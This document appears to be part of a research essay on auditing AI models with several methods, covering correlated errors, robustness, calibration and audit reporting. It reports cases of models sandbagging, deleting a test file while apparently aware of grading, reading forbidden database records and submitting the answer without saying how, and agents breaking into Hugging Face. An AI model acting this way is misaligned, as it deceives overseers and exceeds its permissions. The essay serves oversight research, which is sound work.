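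A disagreement still carries information. If the methods' errors are independent, a positive probe and a negative test raise the probability from 5 to 15 percent, about 30 times what it would be if both were negative. An auditor who calls the conflict inconclusive and goes back to 5 percent discards this information. A disagreement can also lower the probability. If the probe wrongly flagged 40 percent of benign models, the same results would reduce it to about 4 percent.

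Agreement is much weaker evidence when the methods share errors. A positive behavioral test alone gives a probability of 39 percent. A positive probe raises this to 83 percent if the errors are independent, but only to 46 percent if the methods share false alarms as in the table. Split results become more informative, because a benign model that sets off the test now usually sets off the probe too, so a false alarm is a less likely explanation when only the test is positive.

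Methods can also miss the same things. If the test missed every model that the probe missed, two negative results would leave a probability of 1.2 percent instead of 0.5 percent. In an extreme case, both of the diffing methods that Kempf and colleagues used missed the assumption that the user was female, because it hardly ever appeared in the replies they analyzed.

The test of AI-text detectors shows how strongly real errors can coincide. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays, and 89 essays were flagged by at least one. If the errors were independent, the detectors would have to flag at least 79 percent of the essays on average for all seven to agree on 18. Each essay would then have at most about a 1 in 60,000 chance of not being flagged at all, but no detector flagged two of the essays. The errors were not independent, so agreement among all seven detectors is much weaker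 evidence than seven independent flags would be.

A study's design sometimes guarantees that two methods will share errors. A deception probe trained on an LLM judge's labels, like Zhang and colleagues' probe, will learn the judge's mistakes, so its agreement with the judge won't reveal them.

Auditors rarely know the numbers in this example. Even the sandbagging game had too few models to provide error rates, and measuring how often two methods fail together takes even more data. The calculation can still show how much a conclusion depends on assumptions about shared errors. Auditors should do the calculation themselves instead of giving a language model the prior and asking for an overall verdict. When Laubrock stated a base rate in the prompt, base models adjusted their answers by less than the base rate warranted, and most post-trained models adjusted theirs by more.

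### Philosophers on varied and conflicting evidence

Philosophers of science have long debated how much support from several methods strengthens a result. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) discusses using several methods to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. A result is robust if independent methods all find it. Such a result is more convincing because methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to produce the same error. Wimsatt also warns that some results only look robust. The main example is a group of mathematical models in biology that all implied that natural selection between groups is weak, but shared simplifying assumptions that favored this conclusion.

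Both diffing methods found an increase in tables in the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and this finding is robust in Wimsatt's sense. On a five-point scale of abstraction, Kempf and colleagues rated the annotators' description 3.0 and the SAE pipeline's 1.33, so a reader could easily miss that the two descriptions are of the same change. However, the same model judged both findings, so it could have made the same mistake twice. The text search that confirmed the increase is the most valuable of the three checks because it didn't use a language model.

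*Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) uses a model in which two positive results from the same instrument are sometimes better evidence than one from each of two instruments. In a simple version, an instrument has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. Otherwise, it gives a positive result at random 25 percent of the time, whatever the truth. One positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and one from each of two such instruments gives a combined ratio of 4. Two positive results from the same instrument have a ratio of 5, because an unreliable instrument would rarely give two positives in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument is reliable.

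Anthropic similarly relied on repetition when it trusted the NLA's many mentions of grading around the deleted test file. This is reasonable if the NLA's errors are random, but not if it kept repeating a cue from the system prompt.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, shows that varied evidence is stronger after all when unreliable instruments are systematically biased. Suppose that an unreliable instrument in the example has a 25 percent chance of being permanently stuck on positive and is otherwise stuck on negative. A second positive from the same instrument then adds nothing, so the ratio stays at 2, while positives from two instruments with independent biases still give a ratio of 4.

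The dispute continues, because Claveau also found complications when instruments are only partly independent. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* models reliable instruments that make random errors and unreliable ones that are biased but not fully predictable. In this model, varied evidence is still sometimes weaker, but under a much narrower range of conditions. For NLAs, systematic bias seems the more realistic assumption, because descriptions from the same transcript all depend on the same prompt. Anthropic's later finding that probes agreed with the NLA about grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was therefore better evidence than more descriptions from the same NLA would have been.

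Using different instruments doesn't guarantee independent errors, however. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish methods that rely on different materials, assumptions or theories from methods whose results are probabilistically independent. They show that methods can differ in the first sense and still confirm a hypothesis less together than one of them does alone. This would happen in the worked example if the probe also flagged every benign model that the behavioral test wrongly flagged. Two positive results would then give a probability of 34 percent, lower than the 39 percent from the behavioral test alone.

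In the sandbagging game, quirks in the benign models also caused false alarms in both transcript reading and probes. An auditor who saw both methods flag Baobab could easily have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

Stegenga has also argued that philosophers focus too much on agreement. Different methods often give conflicting results, or results in forms that are hard to compare, and scientists have no generally accepted rule for combining them. The blue team had this problem with Cedar, which had clean transcripts but high probe scores. Bayes' rule could combine the two results in principle, but the team didn't have the error rates needed to apply it.

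*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) offers a standard that auditors can use without those numbers. A new method adds useful variety if it can rule out a competing explanation of the earlier results. For example, Cedar's high probe scores might have come from a habit of speech like Baobab's. Training on one demonstration helped rule this out, because a habit of speech wouldn't explain the large rise in the model's scores. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) argues that Schupbach's account has limits when the agreement is between theoretical models. This matters less for audits, which mostly compare measurements.

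### When to explain away a result

When methods disagree, auditors can almost always find a reason to dismiss one of the results. They often believe the alarming result and assume the other method missed the problem. They may instead believe the reassuring result and attribute the alarm to a fault in the method that raised it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview interprets a lack of evidence from SAEs in two ways. When the SAEs showed no sign of grader awareness as the model deleted the test file, Anthropic suspected that they were too limited to detect it. In another episode, the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search query that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it without saying how it had found it. No worrying features were active when it wrote the query, and Anthropic took this as a sign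 that the query was an accident.

In the database episode, SAE features related to cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The SAEs could therefore detect related concepts in that transcript, so the lack of such activity earlier is informative. It isn't conclusive, because features that respond to having an answer might not respond to a plan to get it. In the test-file episode, the lack of relevant activity is weak evidence, because Anthropic didn't show that its SAEs could detect grader awareness at all.

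More generally, an auditor can discount a negative result to the extent that the method would probably have been negative anyway. The likelihood ratio of a negative result is

(1 − sensitivity) / specificity

so it is close to 1 for a method that misses most real cases. If we treat the model's own remarks about testing as the ground truth, a negative NLA reading in the audit of Mythos Preview has a ratio of 0.73 / 0.93, or about 0.78. It lowers the odds of awareness by only about a fifth, so it is little reassurance.

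An alarm is also weak evidence if the method would probably have raised it whether or not the model had a problem. By that standard, the blue team was right to ignore the deception probe on Oak, which had failed its validation check, but had less reason to ignore the one on Cedar.

Following either habit every time changes an audit's error rates. In the worked example with independent errors, an auditor who always believes the alarm will flag 920 of the 1,000 models with the property, but also 2,755 benign ones, so only a quarter of the flagged models will have the property. An auditor who always believes the reassuring result will flag only 95 benign models but miss 520 of the models with the property.

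An explanation for an unwelcome result is more credible if it has survived a test. Karvonen and colleagues' null result could have been due to poor use of the tools, but that explanation became less convincing when other predictors, more tool calls and better instructions made no difference. The researchers also restored the claims they had filtered out for reasons such as confounded edits or unstable behavior, and their conclusions stayed the same. The suggestion that the tools would work better on more sophisticated behaviors has not been tested in a similar way.

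High stakes can justify acting on an alarm that is probably false. A developer might reasonably delay a release because of a 15 percent chance that a model is hiding its hacking ability. But the audit should still report the probability as 15 percent, because the harm a mistake would cause does not affect how likely the model is to be hiding that ability.

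## How to design and report an audit that uses several methods

Auditors can explain away almost any unwelcome result if they choose their rules after seeing it. In the procedure below, they choose most of the rules in advance. As a running example, suppose a team wants to know whether an imaginary assistant called Marten flatters its users. The team has 1,000 real requests in which a user asks Marten to mark an essay out of ten and claims to have written it.

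### The procedure

1. State the claim and its kind. "Marten is sycophantic" could refer to its replies, its activations or its reasons. The team's claim is that Marten gives some essays at least one point more because the user claims to have written them. This is a claim about a cause, so only an experiment can confirm it. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals need clear criteria for success or failure, and the one-point limit gives this claim such a criterion.

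2. Choose methods whose errors have different causes. An LLM judge reads each essay and reply and flags undeserved praise. A probe scores Marten's activations. The judge may misjudge the essay and the probe may respond to cheerful wording, so they have few reasons to make the same mistake. Two analyses of the same data are a much weaker check. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, had six models advise households on whether to vote for a tax to improve water quality. Two ways of estimating the most a household should pay agreed well, but both used the same votes. A different question format exposed a conflict. Claude Haiku 4.5 always recommended voting yes at $3,000 a year, but when the researchers asked it for the maximum, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650.

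3. Run every method on the same items. Otherwise the items may explain a difference between the results. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared human and LLM ratings of how cautious models are. The correlation was 0.63 when the LLM ratings covered all 2,500 replies and 0.78 when they covered only the 300 that people had rated. (Contreras had chosen those 300 to include a wide range of LLM ratings, which tends to raise a correlation.)

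4. Calibrate each method on models with known answers, including benign ones. The team needs a model that it has trained to flatter and several that don't flatter but have suspicious habits, such as enthusiasm about everything. In the sandbagging game, habits like these set off false alarms in more than one method. A few benign models are not enough. A method that raises no alarm on three of them could still have a false positive rate as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It would take 59 benign models without an alarm to show that the rate is below 5 percent.

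5. Fix the thresholds and a rule for conflicts before looking at Marten's results. The team sets both thresholds on the calibration models. It also writes down that an experiment will decide any conflict between the judge and the probe, and that a conflict it can't test will stay open. Alexander and Kling saved their predictions in a version-control system before their second round of tests, which lets readers check that the predictions came first.

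6. Keep the analysts blind to one another's results. Someone who knows that the probe flagged a reply will read the judge's verdict on it differently. In *AuditBench*, reading another auditor's summaries made the investigator more likely to miss a behavior that it otherwise almost always found.

7. Settle conflicts by intervention where possible. The team rewrites the request so that a stranger wrote the essay, collects 30 marks for each version and compares the averages. If marks for the same essay have a standard deviation of one point, an unaffected essay would show a one-point drop less than once in 10,000 experiments. The team does this for every flagged reply and for a random sample of the others, because it would otherwise never learn what both methods missed.

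The calibration in step 4 matters even for a method as simple as counting words. Contreras counted phrases that signal a refusal, but did not interpret the counts because they had a correlation of −0.42 with human ratings of guardedness. Without that check, their correlation of 0.39 with how guarded the models said they were would have looked like support for the models' self-descriptions.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

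Two methods can agree about flattery because both respond to something else, such as reply length. An auditor can detect this by using the same methods to measure a second trait. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a table showing how each combination of trait and method correlates with every other.

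Suppose that the team scores 100 models for flattery and wordiness, using both a judge and probes. The figures are invented.

| | Flattery, judge | Wordiness, judge | Flattery, probe | Wordiness, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, judge | (0.90) | | | |
| Wordiness, judge | 0.65 | (0.92) | | |
| Flattery, probe | **0.50** | 0.48 | (0.85) | |
| Wordiness, probe | 0.45 | **0.70** | 0.60 | (0.88) |

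The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with itself when the team repeats it. The bold figures show how well the two methods agree about the same trait.

Campbell and Fiske's most basic requirement is that the bold figures are clearly above zero, and both are. Each bold figure should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, here 0.48 and 0.45. Wordiness passes easily, but flattery barely does. Ideally, each bold figure is also higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, here 0.65 and 0.60. Flattery fails this test because the judge's flattery scores correlate more strongly with its own wordiness scores than with the probe's flattery scores. The last requirement is that the traits correlate in the same pattern whichever methods the team uses, and checking this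 takes at least three traits.

An auditor who reported only the 0.50 could claim that two independent methods agree about flattery. The full matrix shows that most of this agreement could come from long replies. The team could check this by comparing replies of equal length.

Campbell and Fiske found that researchers usually published only part of such a matrix, either one trait measured by two methods or several traits measured by one method. With either part alone, readers can't compare the effect of sharing a trait with the effect of sharing a method. Campbell and Fiske reconstructed one full matrix from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates may mostly have been rating how much they liked each child.

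### What 25 models said about themselves

Contreras tested whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behavior. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality questionnaires, which may not suit language models. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers formed five traits. They were stable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between the first 15 runs and the last 15.

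Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests. Each of three LLM judges rated every reply except those from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-description and people | Self-description and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
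| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People's ratings of the models' behavior agreed moderately with LLM judges' ratings, but the models' self-descriptions agreed little with either. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

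Noisy human ratings can't explain this. The highest correlation that two imperfect measures can be expected to show is

maximum correlation = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

For guardedness, the reliabilities are 0.975 and 0.62, so the maximum is 0.78, far above the observed −0.14. For verbosity, the maximum is only 0.56, so the observed 0.40 indicates fairly good agreement, although its confidence interval includes zero.

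The result for responsiveness illustrates the risk of checking one automated measure only against another. An auditor who compared the self-descriptions only with the LLM judges would find a correlation of 0.53 and might consider the self-descriptions valid, but the human ratings support them much less. Contreras suggests that models and judges may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, since length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the match. However, the evidence that people and LLM judges really differ is thin (p = 0.04, uncorrected for testing five traits).

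Contreras also computed a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but it compares the new questionnaire with a human personality inventory, not with the ratings of behavior. None of its 25 correlations was significant after correction. The table above pairs each trait only with itself, so it is one of Campbell and Fiske's fragments. Some of the agreement between people and judges could reflect a general impression of each model, and correlations between different traits would show how much.

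The questionnaire format may also account for part of the gap. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of statements, the two sets of answers were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07). A model may therefore describe itself differently in a survey than it would in conversation. People show a similar gap. In one matrix that Campbell and Fiske reviewed, military officers and their subordinates both rated the officers on 11 aspects of leadership. For each aspect, the matrix gives the correlation between the officers' ratings and the subordinates' ratings. Only one of these 11 correlations was higher than every correlation between the officers' ratings of one aspect and the subordinates' ratings of another. None was higher than the correlations between different aspects rated by the same group.

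### When access to activations is worth its cost

Marten's developer might refuse to share activations because they could reveal trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an auditor loses without them and whether more data or computing power can make up for the loss.

In their main test, they trained small neural networks to detect lies that four open models had been instructed to tell about simple true-or-false statements. The networks differed in how many labeled transcripts they were trained on and how much of the model they had access to. The table gives average AUROCs. The figure for 100 transcripts without activations is approximate, because it is the score with more transcripts minus the reported gain from adding them.

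| Labeled transcripts | No activations | Activations from one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A detector given 100 transcripts and activations from the layer nearest the output did slightly better than one given 3,000 transcripts and no activations. Adding that layer raised the detector's score by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts. An auditor negotiating for access could therefore ask for only that layer and lose little, at least for this kind of lie. The benefit varied between models, though. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral, which also gained from deeper layers, and 0.08 for Gemma.

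These figures probably exaggerate the value of activations, because the detectors without them received only a compressed count of the words in each question and reply. An LLM judge could expose many of these lies by checking whether the reply was true. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources. Before paying for access to activations, an auditor should compare the probe with a strong model that reads only the transcript, as in the tests of interpretability tools on natural behaviors.

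Access also helped much less with kinds of lie that were not in the training data. With full access and all the data, the AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on others. When a model deliberately picked a wrong answer to a hazardous question, the AUROC was near chance for both Llama and Mistral. More training transcripts made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse on average, perhaps because the detectors became more specialized.

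How much access helps also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues also estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, using small artificial classifiers. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detector was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. In another test, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the classifier's output for a different input. An auditor who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, and needed activations to do better.

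Marten has good reason to request activations if the judge misses many flattering replies from the calibration models and a probe catches them. Permission to send the model new prompts matters more, because step 7 depends on it. Auditors don't always get that permission. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could not query the main model involved, had to keep to seven agreed questions, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

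### What the report should contain

The report should list every method the team tried, including those that failed calibration or found nothing. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the team tried only the two methods that agreed or tried six and reported only those two.

An audit should report each null result with the smallest effect that the test could reliably have detected. For a difference between averages, a test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. By a similar calculation, Contreras's 25 models gave an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.53 or higher. Contreras notes that detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. If a method finds no cases in n independent items, the true rate could still be about 3/n, so after 100 clean replies it could still be 3 percent.

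The report should also give the full agreement table with counts, because a single kappa doesn't show which method raised more alarms. Marten's table might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Judge | Probe | Replies | Tested by experiment | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Not flagged | Flagged | 50 | 42 | 18 |
| Flagged | Not flagged | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | 900 | 100 (random sample) | 2 |

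Kappa is 0.43, but the counts are more useful because they show what each method added. The judge alone would have found 31 confirmed cases. The probe added 18 more but also raised 24 false alarms. If the audit had started with the probe, it would have found 45 confirmed cases, and the judge would have added only four.

Finally, the report should state the conclusion under each reading of any conflict that remains. The team couldn't test ten of the conflicts, perhaps because the essays were so personal that no stranger could have written them. The experiments confirmed 49 flagged cases, and the random sample suggests about 18 more among the 900 unflagged replies. The total is therefore about 67 of the 1,000 replies if all ten untested conflicts are false alarms, and about 77 if all are real. The random sample adds more uncertainty than the conflicts do, because two confirmed cases in 100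 are compatible with anything from 2 to 63 cases among the 900. With both sources of uncertainty included, the total could be anywhere from 51 to 122.

The summary of this audit could read as follows.

> Marten inflated its marks in an estimated 6.7 to 7.7 percent of requests from users who claimed to have written the essay. The estimate is 6.7 percent if none of the ten flagged replies that the auditors could not test had inflated marks, and 7.7 percent if all ten did. Sampling error widens the range to 5.1 to 12.2 percent, because the auditors tested only 100 of the 900 replies that neither the judge nor the probe flagged. Both methods flagged 30 replies, and only one method flagged another 70. Experiments that changed the stated author confirmed inflated marks in 27 of the 30, and in 22 of the 60 others that the auditors could test. Without the probe, the audit would have missed 18 of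 the 49 confirmed cases. The auditors also tried sparse autoencoder features, but these detected only 2 of 40 flattering replies from a model trained to flatter, so the lack of active features in Marten is not evidence that it doesn't flatter. Marks did not detectably change when users said they were professors, in a test that had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points.

### Cost, choice and false precision

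This procedure costs more than running one method. In the example, the experiments need 11,400 replies from Marten, which most developers can afford. Screening with the judge and the probe saves money, because experiments on all 1,000 requests would need 60,000 replies. A team that can afford the full set doesn't need the judge or the probe. The calibration models are the larger expense, since few auditors could train or collect 59 benign ones. A team on a small budget should use fewer methods rather than skip calibration, because a result with unknown error rates is hard to weigh against another.

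Using several methods also gives auditors more freedom to pick the result they want. Suppose a model has a hidden problem and each of five methods detects it 60 percent of the time, with independent errors. At least one method will miss the problem 92 percent of the time, so a developer who can choose which method to publish can nearly always publish a clean result. Similarly, if each method has a false positive rate of 5 percent, at least one of the five will flag a benign model 23 percent of the time, and an auditor looking for a scandal can publish that result.

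Researchers have similar freedom in choosing the analysis. When Contreras used only the four requests written for each trait, instead of all 20, the correlation between self-description and human ratings changed from 0.18 to −0.42 for responsiveness and from −0.14 to 0.35 for guardedness. Contreras treats these results as hypotheses to test because they rest on few ratings. An earlier version of the paper also had a scoring error, and fixing it removed a positive result for guardedness. The paper lists this and its other corrections, along with every departure from the original plan.

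A rule fixed in advance can turn out to be a bad one. Contreras had planned to use a standard statistical test to set the number of traits. The test gave 19, most of them apparently artifacts of the method, so Contreras compared several solutions and chose five. Auditors should be free to depart from their plan in this way, as long as they report the departure and the result the original rule would have given.

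Precise figures can also make an audit look more certain than it is. The tools for checking methods have errors too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin tested the quality measures in the standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders, concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, and found others noisier than researchers had assumed. Error rates from calibration also may not apply to the model under audit, as shown by the fall from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie. Consistency between results doesn't remove this doubt. The two newest models that Alexander and Kling tested passed every check of economic logic that the researchers could score, yet the values they gave for cleaner water were about four and six times those people gave.

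This objection applies most strongly to a single probability that combines all the evidence, as in the Bayesian example. The counts in Marten's table are safer, because they only describe what happened. An auditor who has calibrated a method on one kind of behavior and applied it to another should report the counts and leave out the probability.

### Audit standards and the US commitments

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on AI safety. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. In The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported on December 4 that each company will hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety. The companies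 also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

The published commitments don't specify how auditors should handle conflicting evidence, which methods they must use, or whether they must disclose null results. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline.

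Goyal and colleagues cite recent laws in New York City, California and the EU that require audits or related assessments of some systems. A bill in the US Congress would require audits of frontier developers. But Goyal and colleagues also cite research from 2022 that found a lack of clear standards for effective audits. California's law on frontier models requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these so narrowly that the Hugging Face break-in did not count.

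The accord as published would let an auditor run a judge and a probe, get opposite results, and report only the reassuring one. A company that wants a more credible audit could have its contract require the auditor to report the full agreement table and list every method tried.
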